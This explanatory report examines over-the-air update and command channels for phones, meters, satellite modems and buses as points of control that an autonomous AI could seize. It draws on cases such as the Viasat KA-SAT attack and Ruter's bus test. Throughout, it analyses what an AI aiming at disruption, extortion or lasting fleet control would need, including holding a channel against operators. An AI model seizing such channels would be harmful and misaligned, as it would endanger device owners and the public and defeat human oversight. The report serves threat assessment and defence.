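# Over-the-air update channels as points of control an autonomous AI could seize

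## How a remote update or command reaches a fleet

An over-the-air (OTA) update is new software that a device receives over a network and installs without a technician present. Phones have long received software this way, and cars, electricity meters, solar inverters and industrial equipment increasingly do too. A fleet is all the devices that take updates or commands from the same central system. Some fleets include millions of devices, and the central system can change all of them. An autonomous AI (an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each one) that gained control of such a system might be able to control the whole fleet.

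"One central system" is shorthand for the several people and machines that handle an update before any device runs it, each with a different power over it. Some of the most drastic things a central system can do involve no update.

### Writing, building and signing

Firmware is the software built into a device that runs its hardware. When a maker fixes a flaw in a heating controller's firmware, the update channel is the whole path from the corrected source code to the corrected controller. *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021) describes such a path for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes the internet's technical standards. The document is advisory and real products depart from it, but most of the steps recur wherever devices update themselves.

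A developer first changes the source code, the text that programmers write and read. A build system, usually a set of automated servers, then turns that text into the machine code that the controller will run. It packages this code as a single file, the firmware image, which may be some kilobytes for a simple sensor and several megabytes for a device that runs Linux. Colleagues who review the repair mostly read the source code rather than the image, so their review does not cover changes that whoever controls the build system could make to the image.

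The maker then writes a manifest, a short file that says which models the image fits, how new it is, and where to fetch it. Someone has to sign the manifest with the signing key, a secret number the maker uses to mark software as its own.

A digital signature depends on two very large numbers generated as a pair. The maker keeps one, the private key, secret and puts the other, the public key, in every device. To sign a file, the signer's computer calculates the file's fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one character of the file changes. It then combines the fingerprint with the private key to produce the signature, which is sent with the file. The device calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. The public key can safely be known to everyone, because nobody can make signatures with it and, if the cryptography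 is sound, nobody can work out the private key from it in any practical length of time.

*Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) explains that a valid signature shows that a particular key holder signed the code and that nobody has altered it since. The signature does not show the quality of the code.

Cooper and his co-editors treat the signer as a role distinct from the developer. The signer checks who is submitting the code and whether they are authorized to request a signature, may examine the code further, and may need two or more trusted people to approve the request. The signer can work for the company that wrote the software or for an independent one. In a small firm, one person could easily hold both roles, which would then be separate in name only.

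### Delivery, checking and restart

The signed files then go to an update server. In the architecture that Moran and colleagues propose, the firmware's author gives the firmware to the device operator, the company that runs the fleet day to day, and the operator decides whether and when to deploy it. The author has no permission to put it on the server or start an update. Within a company that both makes and runs its devices, a release manager typically makes that decision and may send the update to a small share of the fleet first. The technology does not require this separation of roles, and in the worked example near the end of their document, the author uploads the image and the manifest straight to the server.

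A program that Moran and colleagues call the status tracker records which version each device runs. A device's controller can check in periodically for updates, or the tracker can notify it, which is quicker. The tracker can also trigger the installation remotely, so its operator chooses which devices change and when. The company whose network carries the files has much less power, because it can delay an update but can't alter one without breaking the signature.

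The controller reads the manifest before it fetches the image. It checks that the signer is authorized, that the update fits its model, and that the version is newer than the one it already runs. The last check matters because an old version still carries a valid signature, along with any flaws the maker has since fixed. If the checks pass, the controller downloads the image, verifies it, stores it and restarts. During the restart, a small program called the bootloader verifies the image again and runs it. Many designs keep the previous version in storage in case the new one fails to start. Finally, the controller reports its new version to the tracker.

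All of this checking relies on the device holding the right public key. If someone could swap the key, the device would accept a stranger's signature. Makers therefore fix in place a root of trust, the key or code that the device uses to check everything else. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the iPhone's root of trust. Apple writes code containing its public key into read-only memory when the chip is made, and no later update can change it. When the phone switches on, this code checks Apple's signature on the bootloader, the bootloader checks the signature on the core of the operating system, and the phone starts only if both checks pass. If the bootloader fails its check, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer by cable and restore it to factory settings.

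A maker cannot repair start-up code that it cannot change, so Moran and colleagues recommend that such code use signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. They use the term "trust provisioning authority" for whoever installs the keys and the rules about who may sign what. This is usually the maker. The role is easy to overlook because most of its work is done before the device reaches a customer, but it determines whose signatures the device will accept.

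Apple adds a further check when an update is installed. Apple's *Secure software updates* explains that the device sends an Apple server the fingerprints of the software it is about to install, its unique chip number, and a random number used only once. The server compares the fingerprints with the versions Apple currently permits and, if they match, signs an approval valid only for that device. Apple can therefore withdraw an old version with known flaws by ceasing to approve it. No iPhone can update without a connection to Apple, even when the files come from a nearby Mac.

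The last step of an update is more complicated in a car, which contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run the engine, brakes, seats and other parts. According to Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, the car's communications unit generally downloads the package, verifies it and passes each piece to the right control unit. A failed installation matters more in a car than on a phone, because a half-finished update may leave the car unable to drive, whereas one broken phone app barely affects the others. John Vangelov, a manager at Ford, described one precaution at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Software Updates in Automotive Electronic Control Units* (2017). Ford's system first checks which parts are in the vehicle and withholds the update if it finds a combination that Ford does not recognise.

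A device's owner often has no part in updating it. Moran and colleagues expect small connected devices to update automatically, partly because many have no screen on which to ask for approval. They expect laptops and other general-purpose machines to take account of the user's preferences and consent. They also say a device in critical infrastructure could reject any firmware not signed by both its author and the device's operator.

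### Software, settings and commands

Besides sending new software, a central system can change a setting, which is a value that the existing software reads, such as a price or a voltage limit. It can also send a command to do something the device can already do, such as lock, erase itself or disconnect. These instructions travel over the command channel. An administrator usually issues them from a management console, a program for sending updates and commands to a fleet.

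Changing settings alone can alter how a whole fleet behaves. In 2015 the manufacturer Enphase sent new settings to its microinverters in Hawaii, the small units that convert the output of rooftop solar panels for household use. The old settings made the units disconnect too quickly when something went wrong on the grid, and the new ones made them more tolerant. Fairley reports in *800,000 Microinverters Remotely Retrofitted on Oahu* that the job took a single day. Enphase estimated that working remotely had saved tens of millions of dollars.

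Phones and office computers commonly receive software updates, settings changes, and commands to lock or wipe the device from a single service, such as those described in Apple's *Intro to device management*. People who enrol their own phones can end the enrolment at any time. If an employer owns the phone and enrols it automatically, the employer can arrange that only the service can end the enrolment. Commands also depend on Apple, because they reach a phone only if it can connect to Apple's notification service.

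The differences are unusually clear for British electricity and gas meters, because the Data Communications Company (DCC), which carries messages to them, publishes a list of every request it will accept. The table gives six of these requests. The permitted senders and the "critical" label come from the specification DCC (2025) issued in March 2025. The target response times come from a marked-up draft of the UK government's *DCC User Interface Services Schedule* (2015), so they show what the system's planners intended and may not match today's figures. For an older generation of meters, DCC's *SEC Appendix AM* defines a critical instruction as one that could affect the energy supply to the premises or the security of a device there, excluding instructions that add to a customer's credit.

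| Request | Kind | Who may send it | Critical | Target response, 2015 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update Import Tariff | Setting | Electricity or gas supplier | Yes | 30 seconds |
| Update Device Configuration (Voltage) | Setting | Electricity distributor | No | 30 seconds |
| Disable Supply | Command | Electricity or gas supplier | Yes | 30 seconds |
| Enable Supply | Command | Electricity supplier | Yes | 30 seconds |
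| Update Firmware | New software: delivery | Electricity or gas supplier | No | 24 hours |
| Activate Firmware | New software: start | Electricity or gas supplier | Yes | 30 seconds |

An update here takes two requests, one to deliver the image and one to activate it. Delivery is not critical, presumably because the image changes nothing in the meter until the supplier activates it, which leaves the supplier time to reconsider. Disable Supply has no such pause. It operates the remote disconnect, a switch in the meter that lets the utility cut or restore supply from a distance. The distributor, which runs the local wires, may change the voltage settings but may not send this command.

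A remote disconnection requires no developer, build system or firmware signing key, because the meter already has the software that obeys the command. The same is true of remotely wiping a phone. The safeguard for a command is a check on the sender. DCC checks five things: that the sender has a secure connection with a valid certificate, that the message has the right form, that it carries the sender's own digital signature, that this sender may make this request of this particular meter, and that the data are complete and valid. These checks are serious, but they test identity and permission, and a message from a supplier's genuine system would carry the supplier's genuine signature whoever controlled that system.

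A device can carry out only the commands its maker provided for, and a meter without a disconnect switch cannot disconnect anyone. New software is far less limited because it can change what the device does, including which commands it accepts and from whom. Moran and colleagues call an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", meaning that the device runs instructions from elsewhere with its owner's or maker's permission. The two channels can overlap, since many management consoles offer a command to install the latest update.

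### Why makers and operators built these channels

For a long time, most devices could not receive remote updates. NIST, the US standards agency, noted in 2018 that a device's firmware may rarely or never change in its lifetime. Vangelov recalled that when a car of the 1980s had a software fault, the owner drove to the dealer and a mechanic replaced the part. From the late 1990s, mechanics could load new software through a diagnostic tool, which took a few minutes, or more than an hour for a car with a lot of software. Carmakers introduced wireless updating partly to shorten that job. The software had also grown, from about 50,000 lines of code in a 1980s car to more than 10 million by the time of the workshop.

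More code in vehicles led to more recalls. Halder and colleagues cite a count of 189 recalls over five years that were caused by software faults alone and affected more than 13 million vehicles. Their examples include 59,000 Volvos with a fault that could shut down the engine and electrical system while the car was moving. They argue that remote updates would have avoided the recalls altogether. This slightly overstates the benefit, because remote updates could have spared owners 59,000 workshop visits, but the cars would still have had the fault until the update arrived.

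Other reasons are more mundane. Jamf, which sells management software for Apple devices, cites a missing device as a reason for a remote wipe. The British list includes requests to record an energy customer's debt, switch a meter to prepayment and restrict access when the tenant changes. Without remote commands, each would usually require a visit.

Security is the strongest reason not to simply remove remote update channels. *ASSURED* (Asokan, Nyman and colleagues, 2018) points out that small connected devices attract attackers because they are hard to update, which leaves known flaws open, and because they mostly run unattended, so nobody notices a break-in. Its example is Mirai, malicious software that took over large numbers of such devices and made them into a network its operators controlled. Many devices sit where a technician cannot reach them at a reasonable cost. Without a remote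 channel, a flaw in them stays until somebody throws the device away, and any intruder who knows of it, human or AI, can use it without access to the maker's servers.

The need for security fixes justifies a way to deliver signed updates to meters, but not a remote disconnect switch, since a meter without one could receive the same fixes. The switch saves site visits and helps the utility manage customers' debts, and the utility has to weigh those benefits against the harm an unauthorized party could do with the same command.

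## What makes a channel a single point of control

A single point of control is a system, key or account whose holder can change or stop most of a fleet of devices without anyone else's consent. The holder is anyone who can use it, with or without authorization. For example, an electricity supplier that can disconnect one meter remotely can send the same command to every meter it serves. Unless something in the system limits this, the supplier's command system is a single point of control. A manufacturer's signing key or a single administrator's login might also be one.

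A single point of control need not be a single point of failure, the engineering term for a part whose breakdown stops a whole system. If a phone maker's update server also held the signing key, whoever controlled the server could change the software on every phone. Yet the phones would keep working with their existing software if the server broke down.

### The five tests

Five questions help to judge how much control a channel gives its holder:

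- Reach: what share of the fleet can the holder affect?
- Authority: what will the devices do when told?
- Speed: how many devices will the holder have affected before anyone can step in?
- Reversibility: how hard is the result to undo?
- Consent: does anyone else have to agree, such as a colleague, another company or the device's owner?

Reach and consent determine whether a channel is a single point of control. If the holder can affect only a tenth of the fleet, or needs a second company's agreement, the channel isn't one. Authority, speed and reversibility determine how much that matters. A console that could only change the display language on every meter in a country would fit the definition but be of little concern.

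Two channels to the same fleet can differ greatly in speed. The planners of Britain's meter system allowed a day for delivering new firmware but only seconds for cutting the supply. A slow channel gives people time to object even when their approval isn't required.

How easily a change can be reversed depends largely on whether the devices can still receive instructions. Enphase could presumably have restored the old settings of its Hawaiian microinverters as quickly as it had changed them, because the units were still online. A command that cuts devices off from the network also rules out remote repair, the cheapest way to fix them.

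Consent can offer less protection than it seems to. If a company requires two people to approve a command but both approvals pass through one console, an intruder who controls the console may be able to supply both. All five tests measure what someone who controls a channel could do with it, not how hard it is to gain that control.

### Backdoors, botnets, monocultures and kill switches

People who worry about remote control of devices often use overlapping terms such as *backdoor*, which NIST's glossary defines as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system. An update channel, by contrast, is documented, and the maker usually advertises it. A backdoor may also carry very little authority. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* gives the example of the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip introduced in 1993 with a system of stored keys that would give the US government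 access. Most people call it a backdoor, though "undocumented" fits it badly because the government announced the scheme openly. It would have let officials read what the chip had encrypted, but not control a fleet of telephones.

A botnet is a network of infected devices under common command, like the one built with Mirai. The US Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) describes four botnets that together had infected more than three million devices, mostly video recorders, web cameras and Wi-Fi routers. Their operators had to infect those devices and set up a system for commanding them, whereas someone who takes over a maker's update channel gets a system the devices already accept updates from. Once a botnet is running, its command servers are also a single point of control. The authorities therefore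 targeted the servers and internet domains the operators used to give orders, without having to clean the infected devices first.

In a software monoculture, many computers run identical software and so share its flaws. Log4j, a piece of open-source software, became the standard example in December 2021, when a serious vulnerability in it became public. According to an official review published by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, developers had built Log4j into millions of systems, so the flaw could affect companies and governments worldwide. But no central system could send an instruction to all of those machines. Attackers had to find and exploit them separately, and defenders had to find and repair them the same way.

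A kill switch remotely disables a device and does nothing else. Some policymakers have proposed requiring one in the chips that run AI systems. NVIDIA objects that such "single-point controls" would be a gift to hackers. It rejects the comparison with remotely wiping a lost phone, because the phone's user controls that feature and can choose not to have it. NVIDIA has a stake in the matter, since it would have to build the switches into its own products, but the distinction is real and amounts to the test of consent. The distinction works less well for a phone managed by an employer, who can wipe it without asking the person carrying it. A kill switch is a single point of control if one holder can use it on most of a fleet, though its authority is narrow.

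### Disruption and control

Someone who takes over a channel might use it for disruption, making the devices stop working, or for control, making them do what the holder wants for as long as the holder wants. News reports of "hijacked" devices often don't distinguish between the two.

*JP 3-12*, the US Department of Defense's doctrine for cyberspace operations, distinguishes between disrupting, destroying and manipulating a target. To disrupt a target is to deny its use completely but temporarily, and to destroy it is to deny its use irreparably. To manipulate is to control or change an opponent's information or systems, and the opponent's network may seem to be working normally until the physical effects appear.

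MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues methods of attack, makes finer distinctions for industrial equipment. "Denial of control" means operators temporarily cannot adjust their equipment, though it may keep running. "Loss of control" means they still cannot issue commands after the interference has ended. "Manipulation of control" means the intruder changes what the equipment does, for instance by altering the temperature or pressure it is set to maintain. How long the manipulation lasts depends on whether the operators detect it. MITRE lists falsifying the readings they see as a separate method.

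Lasting control is much harder than disruption. An intruder who wants to wipe a fleet may need access for only a few minutes. One who wants to keep using the fleet has to keep the devices working and connected, and must either avoid notice or hold the channel while its owner tries to take it back. Disruption can also end an intruder's control, because a device that has lost its connection can't receive further commands. Botnet operators have good reason to leave infected cameras working, since they sell access to them.

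An autonomous AI that aimed to do damage, or to extort something by threatening damage, would only need to be able to disrupt a fleet. To use the fleet for its own purposes, it would have to keep control despite the operators' attempts to recover it. Evidence that someone has disrupted a large fleet therefore supports the worry about damage and extortion far more than the worry about lasting control.

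### The attack on Viasat's satellite modems

On 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine, tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe lost their connection to KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the failure to an intruder who had gained remote access to the part of the network used to manage it. From there, the intruder sent many home modems what Viasat calls "legitimate, targeted management commands", which overwrote key data in their memory and left them unable to rejoin the network.

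Britain, the United States and the European Union attributed the attack to Russia on 10 May 2022, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre. Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive cyber operations.

The best figures for reach come from an August 2023 talk by Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, reported in CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*. Colaluca put the loss at 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems the network served, or between a third and roughly two fifths.

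All the modems that dropped out belonged to one partition, a section of the network for consumer customers. The attack did not affect the government and mobile users Viasat managed directly on the same satellite, or anyone on its other networks. Skylogic, a subsidiary of the previous owner, Eutelsat, was still running the consumer partition on Viasat's behalf.

The intruder disabled tens of thousands of modems in the consumer partition and none outside it, most likely because the partition was separated from the rest of the network. Viasat does not say whether the intruder tried to get across, and since the commands were targeted, the intruder may have spared some modems deliberately. The seized management system was therefore probably a single point of control over the consumer partition, but it was not one over KA-SAT as a whole. Viasat doesn't give the partition's size, but it says that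 the attack affected a majority of the modems that had been active in Ukraine.

The partition mattered more because nobody stopped the commands in time, even though engineers were already working on the problem. At about 3 a.m. UTC, hostile traffic from modems or attached equipment in Ukraine began making it hard for other modems to stay connected. Viasat and Skylogic staff tried to force the offending modems offline, but others took their place. From about 4:15, large numbers of modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over some 45 minutes.

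The hostile traffic came closest to control, since working modems were apparently doing what the attackers wanted. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* reports from Colaluca's talk that the attackers took over thousands of modems and used them to overwhelm the people trying to restore service. Some nine months after the attack, Andrea Valentino in *Aerospace America* quoted Gregory Falco, a co-author of a Johns Hopkins study of it, who saw "absolutely no empirical evidence" for this part of the story. Colaluca's later talk gave more detail, including a flood of more than 100,000 requests in five minutes. Even by Viasat's account, the attackers used these modems to obstruct the recovery, and the company could fight back by disconnecting them.

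The commands had the authority to do more than adjust a setting. The security company SentinelOne identified a program, which it named AcidRain, that erases the memory of modems and routers. The Record's *Viasat confirms report of wiper malware used in Ukraine cyberattack* quotes Viasat's confirmation that the attackers ran this program using a legitimate management command. The command channel in this network could therefore make a modem run software that its maker had never supplied, a power normally associated with the update channel.

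No published account of the attack involves a forged signature or a stolen signing key. Viasat found no tampering with its firmware and no evidence that the attackers had used its normal update process. But according to The Record's account of Colaluca's talk, the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates to the modems and sent the destructive program from there. Perhaps one server handled both updates and commands, or perhaps Viasat learned more after its first report. In either case, the attackers were operating the real management system, so they did not need to imitate it. The SolarWinds intruders did not have to forge a signature either, because they hid their code in updates that the company then signed itself.

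Neither Viasat's report nor the accounts of Colaluca's talk mention a second approval for commands on this scale, or any way for a customer to refuse them. The specialists whom Valentino interviewed wanted more barriers inside the network, so that getting past the outer one would not be enough to reach the modems. They also wanted the system to verify every command, including those from inside the network. Viasat replied that it already had segments and partitions for security. Melody Champlin, of the security company IronNet, pointed out that with more controls, staff may struggle to keep customers connected.

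Champlin's objection is somewhat persuasive for everyday work on individual modems, but much less so for a command sent to thousands at once. Such commands should be rare enough for a second person to review. Verifying where a command came from would have helped less than that review, at least if the check only established that it came from Viasat's own management system.

The attack took most of its effect within an hour, but recovery took months, and much of the work had to be done one customer at a time. Viasat stressed that the modems were physically undamaged and that a factory reset would restore them fully. Some customers' modems promptly received over-the-air updates. Where that did not restore service quickly enough, Viasat decided that replacing the modem was more efficient, and by 30 March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new ones to its distributors. The distributors had to deal with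 the customers because Viasat sold the service wholesale and usually had no direct contact with them. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, according to CCDCOE, and The Record reports that thousands of the modems never resumed operation. Viasat also moved the service to new infrastructure, which took about six months to build.

The outage also affected equipment that Viasat did not know it was serving. Enercon, a German wind turbine manufacturer, used KA-SAT to supervise 5,800 turbines with a total capacity of 11 gigawatts. Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022) reports that Enercon lost remote monitoring and control of the turbines, but they kept running in automatic mode. Germany's cybersecurity agency expected no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had other means of communication.

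Later reports that the turbines "malfunctioned" are therefore misleading. Enercon had lost control of them, and nobody else had gained it. Regaining control was still slow. *Enercon turbines disrupted by satellite cyber attack* (Modern Power Systems, 2022) reports that Enercon had reconnected just over 95% of the affected turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack. Enercon replaced the damaged communications hardware at some wind farms, and others switched to mobile-phone links. The article adds that many of the farms had no backup connection.

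## Cars and buses

A car or bus that loses contact with its maker will generally keep driving, just as Enercon's turbines kept turning after they lost their satellite link. A working link poses a greater risk because the maker can use it to replace software that the vehicle needs to move, and a vehicle, unlike a modem, may be on a motorway when something goes wrong.

### What a maker can reach

The link usually runs through the vehicle's communications unit, or telematics unit, which has its own mobile connection. The entertainment system, which runs the screen, maps and apps, sits behind this unit, as do the controllers for the battery, motor, brakes, steering and doors. A computer called the gateway controls which messages can pass between the vehicle's internal networks. *Assessment of Cybersecurity Risks in State-Operated Connected Electric Passenger Buses in India* identifies the telematics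 unit, the update system and the internal network as places to look for weaknesses in a connected bus.

How much control a maker has over a vehicle remotely depends mostly on what the gateway lets through and which controllers accept remote updates. A bad update to the entertainment system may leave the driver with a blank screen. The battery controller determines whether the battery can supply power, so bad software there can stop the vehicle. Most carmakers began by updating maps and entertainment remotely and left the rest to workshops, but some now update nearly everything remotely. In 2018 Tesla shortened the Model 3's braking distance with a remote update after the magazine Consumer Reports criticised it.

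Door locks mostly fall under the command channel. When an owner unlocks a car with a phone app, the maker's server usually sends the command, so whoever runs the server can unlock the car without the owner. They can often also start the heating and, on some models, move the car a few metres out of a parking space.

Minor updates often install in the background, but for a substantial one the car usually has to be parked with enough charge, and the owner has to agree on the screen or in the app. These conditions protect well against an installation that fails halfway, but less well against a hostile maker or an intruder in the maker's systems, because the maker's own software generally checks whether the car is parked and whether the owner has agreed. Installing the update while parked also doesn't help if the new software only misbehaves once the car is moving.

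### The Ruter test

In August 2025, Ruter, which organises public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region of Akershus, had two electric buses driven into a mine at Sandvika, west of Oslo, where the rock would block outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Bus-News calls the project "Lion Cage", and a Newsday photo caption dates the work to 14 August. Ruter published the results at the end of October.

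Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that testers examined whether the buses might spy on their surroundings and whether the supplier might use its digital access to interfere with them. Spying posed little risk because the cameras had no internet connection and so could not send pictures anywhere.

The VDL bus could not take over-the-air updates, and Ruter lost interest in it. Yutong, by contrast, had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics. A mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card gave access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

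The comparison covered only two buses, one three years older than the other, so it is weak evidence about Chinese and Dutch engineering in general. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* notes that other makers are also adding remote updates, and gives a new Mercedes coach as an example.

Nobody could drive the Yutong bus remotely. *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, cites Movia, the public transport company for eastern Denmark. According to Movia, advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway who presented the findings at a conference said that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is compatible with Ruter's conclusion if "control" means driving. Someone steering a bus through Oslo remotely would need to see where it was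 going, which isn't necessary for cutting its power. The test therefore supports concerns about disruption but gives almost no support to concerns about hijacking.

Ruter's experts also found flaws in a Chinese software update platform whose customers included Yutong. They reported the flaws to the provider, which has since fixed them. Ruter does not say what an intruder could have done with the flaws, so they may have been minor. But the finding raises concerns about the provider's security as well as Yutong's intentions. Most bus operators have probably never heard of the provider, and its other customers would have shared the weakness.

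Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus, the company told the newspaper *Berliner Zeitung* that nothing physically connects the telematics unit to the steering, propulsion or brakes. It said that remote updates affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions and require the operator's explicit approval. Local operators manage features such as warming the cabin before a trip, and Yutong says it has no direct access to those features.

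Part of this denial concerns steering, which Ruter never claimed anyone could control. The conflict is over the power supply. Yutong's list of unconnected systems does not mention the battery, to which Ruter reports access, and a bus without power cannot move. Perhaps the connection Ruter found only reads diagnostic data, in which case they could both be right. Ruter's account deserves more weight because Ruter examined the bus and Yutong has a commercial interest in defending its product. Still, Ruter's public summary contains no measurements and describes no case of anyone stopping the bus remotely. Carscoops adds that Ruter found no evidence of malicious activity.

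### Cutting the connection

Ruter was optimistic about protecting its buses. It said the Yutong bus was easy to isolate because only one route connected its critical functions to the outside world. It also said it could delay incoming signals to inspect updates before they reached the bus, and that it was putting mechanisms in place to do this. It planned locally controlled firewalls and stricter security requirements for future purchases. Ruter wanted to act quickly because later models with more driver assistance will be harder to isolate than today's buses, which are about as sophisticated as a 2016 car.

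In the public debate, this turned into the idea that an operator can deal with the risk by taking out the SIM card. Hanne Nettum Breivik of ITS Norway, a transport technology association, and Arild Tjomsland, who took part in the Lion Cage project, corrected that idea in *ITS Norway mener* (Breivik and Tjomsland, 2026). They write that the testers never demonstrated removing the SIM card. The testers only suggested that an operator might isolate or disconnect the whole communications module that contains it, and further tests were due in autumn 2026. A bus can also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, and a maker can build a SIM into a chip where nobody would find it.

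Breivik and Tjomsland also give a reason to doubt that Ruter will learn much by delaying updates. The maker controls the update process, encrypts it and treats it as its own intellectual property, so an operator that intercepts an update may be unable to read it. Delay would still have some value, because Ruter could block an update that had disabled Yutong buses in another city the day before.

### What Norway, Denmark and the United Kingdom concluded

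*Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), a consultation paper that Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) issued on 19 August, says that a supplier with direct access for updates may be able to affect how a vehicle works, and that this could apply to any modern bus, not only Chinese or electric ones. The ministry thought it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own country's brands directly, but it did not rule out a digital attack by somebody on Norway's buses, wherever the buses came from.

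The ministry worried more about relying on one supplier for a large part of the country's buses. An attack on that supplier could put all of those buses out of service, and the supplier could do much the same by withholding parts. The Norwegian road authority estimated that by 2033, without new measures, about 60% of the country's buses would come from states with which Norway has no security cooperation. Ruter's share was lower. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reports that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses were made in China, and that Oslo had ordered 76 more.

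The ministry proposed guidance rather than a ban. It would advise public buyers to get a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway cooperates on security, and to spread their purchases over several makers. Buyers could depart from the rule that new city buses must be emission-free where security required it, but the ministry wanted a high threshold for this. Tu.no's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026) quotes the transport minister, Jon-Ivar Nygård, as saying that buses matter because the country needs them for civilian and military transport in a crisis. The consultation ran until 19 November 2026.

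Buying from several makers reduces the share of a city's buses that any one maker can stop, but it helps less if the makers rent the same update platform or fit the same telematics unit. Denmark's civil resilience agency raised this point with Movia in September 2025, before Ruter published anything. In a letter reproduced in Økonomiforvaltningen's *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025), the agency said it knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. But it advised Movia to consider whether a compromised component common to many buses could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet, regardless of who made the buses.

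Movia had more reason than Ruter to ask. According to the same papers, which Copenhagen's finance administration gave the city's politicians, Movia needed 613 electric buses for a normal weekday. Chinese makers had built 420 of them, including 262 (43% of the total) made by Yutong. Movia expected the Chinese share to reach 80% by summer 2027, and some of its contracts could run until 2041. European buses would have raised operators' costs by 2.2% to 4.5%, and several European makers had delivered late.

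Movia then commissioned a review from the consultancy EY and published it on 16 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* reports that, according to Movia, the review found no documented reason to consider Chinese buses a greater cybersecurity risk than others. Yutong's documents met all the requirements for software updates. However, EY worked from questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses, so its review shows that Yutong has the right procedures on paper but not whether the telematics unit reaches the power supply. Movia said it would seek clearer contract terms on remote access, updates and incident reporting. Later that month, *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026) reported that many electric buses on Danish roads could be disabled through their internet connection, and that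 Movia would tighten its security.

The British government reached the most reassuring conclusion. According to heise's *Investigation*, its transport department began an inquiry with the National Cyber Security Centre after the news from Norway. In March 2026 a minister declined to reveal anything until the department had informed Parliament's Transport Committee, according to Parallel Parliament's *Buses* (2026). The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, wrote to the committee on 22 May. According to the summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026), Yutong had made just over 600 of England's roughly 30,000 buses, and officials considered the risk managed, partly because staff update these buses in a workshop rather than remotely.

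A workshop visit gives the operator a chance to refuse an update, which is a safeguard if the bus cannot receive updates any other way. The published summary describes the procedure that operators and the maker follow, but it does not cover whether a British Yutong bus would reject software sent over the air, which only a test like Ruter's would show.

### Accidents, flaws and attacks

The best-known demonstration of an attack on a car was in 2015, when the American security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek showed that they could reach a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network and interfere with its transmission, brakes and, at low speed, steering. They got in through a flaw in the entertainment system, which was connected to parts of the vehicle it had no need to control. Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles that July. It could not repair them over the air, so it posted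 USB sticks to the owners or had dealers install the new software. Meanwhile, the mobile operator, Sprint, blocked the connection that the researchers had used, which protected cars that had not yet been updated.

Jason Hughes, a security researcher who owned a Tesla, found flaws in the servers that communicate with Tesla's cars and reported them to the company in March 2017. These flaws came much closer to a single point of control than the weakness Miller and Valasek had found in Jeeps. According to a 2020 article on the news site Electrek, they would have let Hughes send commands to any car in the fleet, including the command to move slowly without a driver. Hughes demonstrated this to Tesla on one car, and Tesla quickly fixed the flaws and paid a $50,000 reward. The Jeep researchers would have had to build up the same reach car by car, although Hughes could send only commands the cars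 already accepted.

The clearest evidence of what a genuine update can do to a moving vehicle comes from a mistake. In October 2025 Jeep's parent company, Stellantis, sent a faulty update to Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids, and some of them lost drive power on the road. Stellantis withdrew the update and sent a correction. The cars could still receive it, so the harm was easier to undo than the damage to Viasat's modems. But the incident shows that on at least one production model, an over-the-air update that passes every check can cut drive power while the vehicle is moving. That makes Ruter's theoretical finding about a bus more plausible, though it doesn't prove anything about Yutong's design.

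Nobody has publicly documented a malicious software update to a whole fleet of vehicles, but in 2010 a dismissed employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, sent malicious commands to more than 100 customers' cars. The former employee used a colleague's login to disable the cars or set off their horns through a device the dealer had fitted to immobilise them when buyers fell behind on their payments. The attacks stopped when the dealer changed its staff's passwords. The case is small and old, and the device came from the dealer rather than the carmaker, but the attack needed no forged signature and hardly any technical skill because the login gave the former employee the same power over the cars that the dealer had.

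### Vehicle security rules

Two United Nations regulations now govern much of this outside the United States. Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, requires a maker to show an approval authority that it manages the risk of attack throughout a vehicle's life, from design to years on the road, including risks from suppliers. The maker must watch for attacks, respond to them and report to the authority at least once a year. It must also consider threats such as attacks through its own servers and abuse of access by its own staff.

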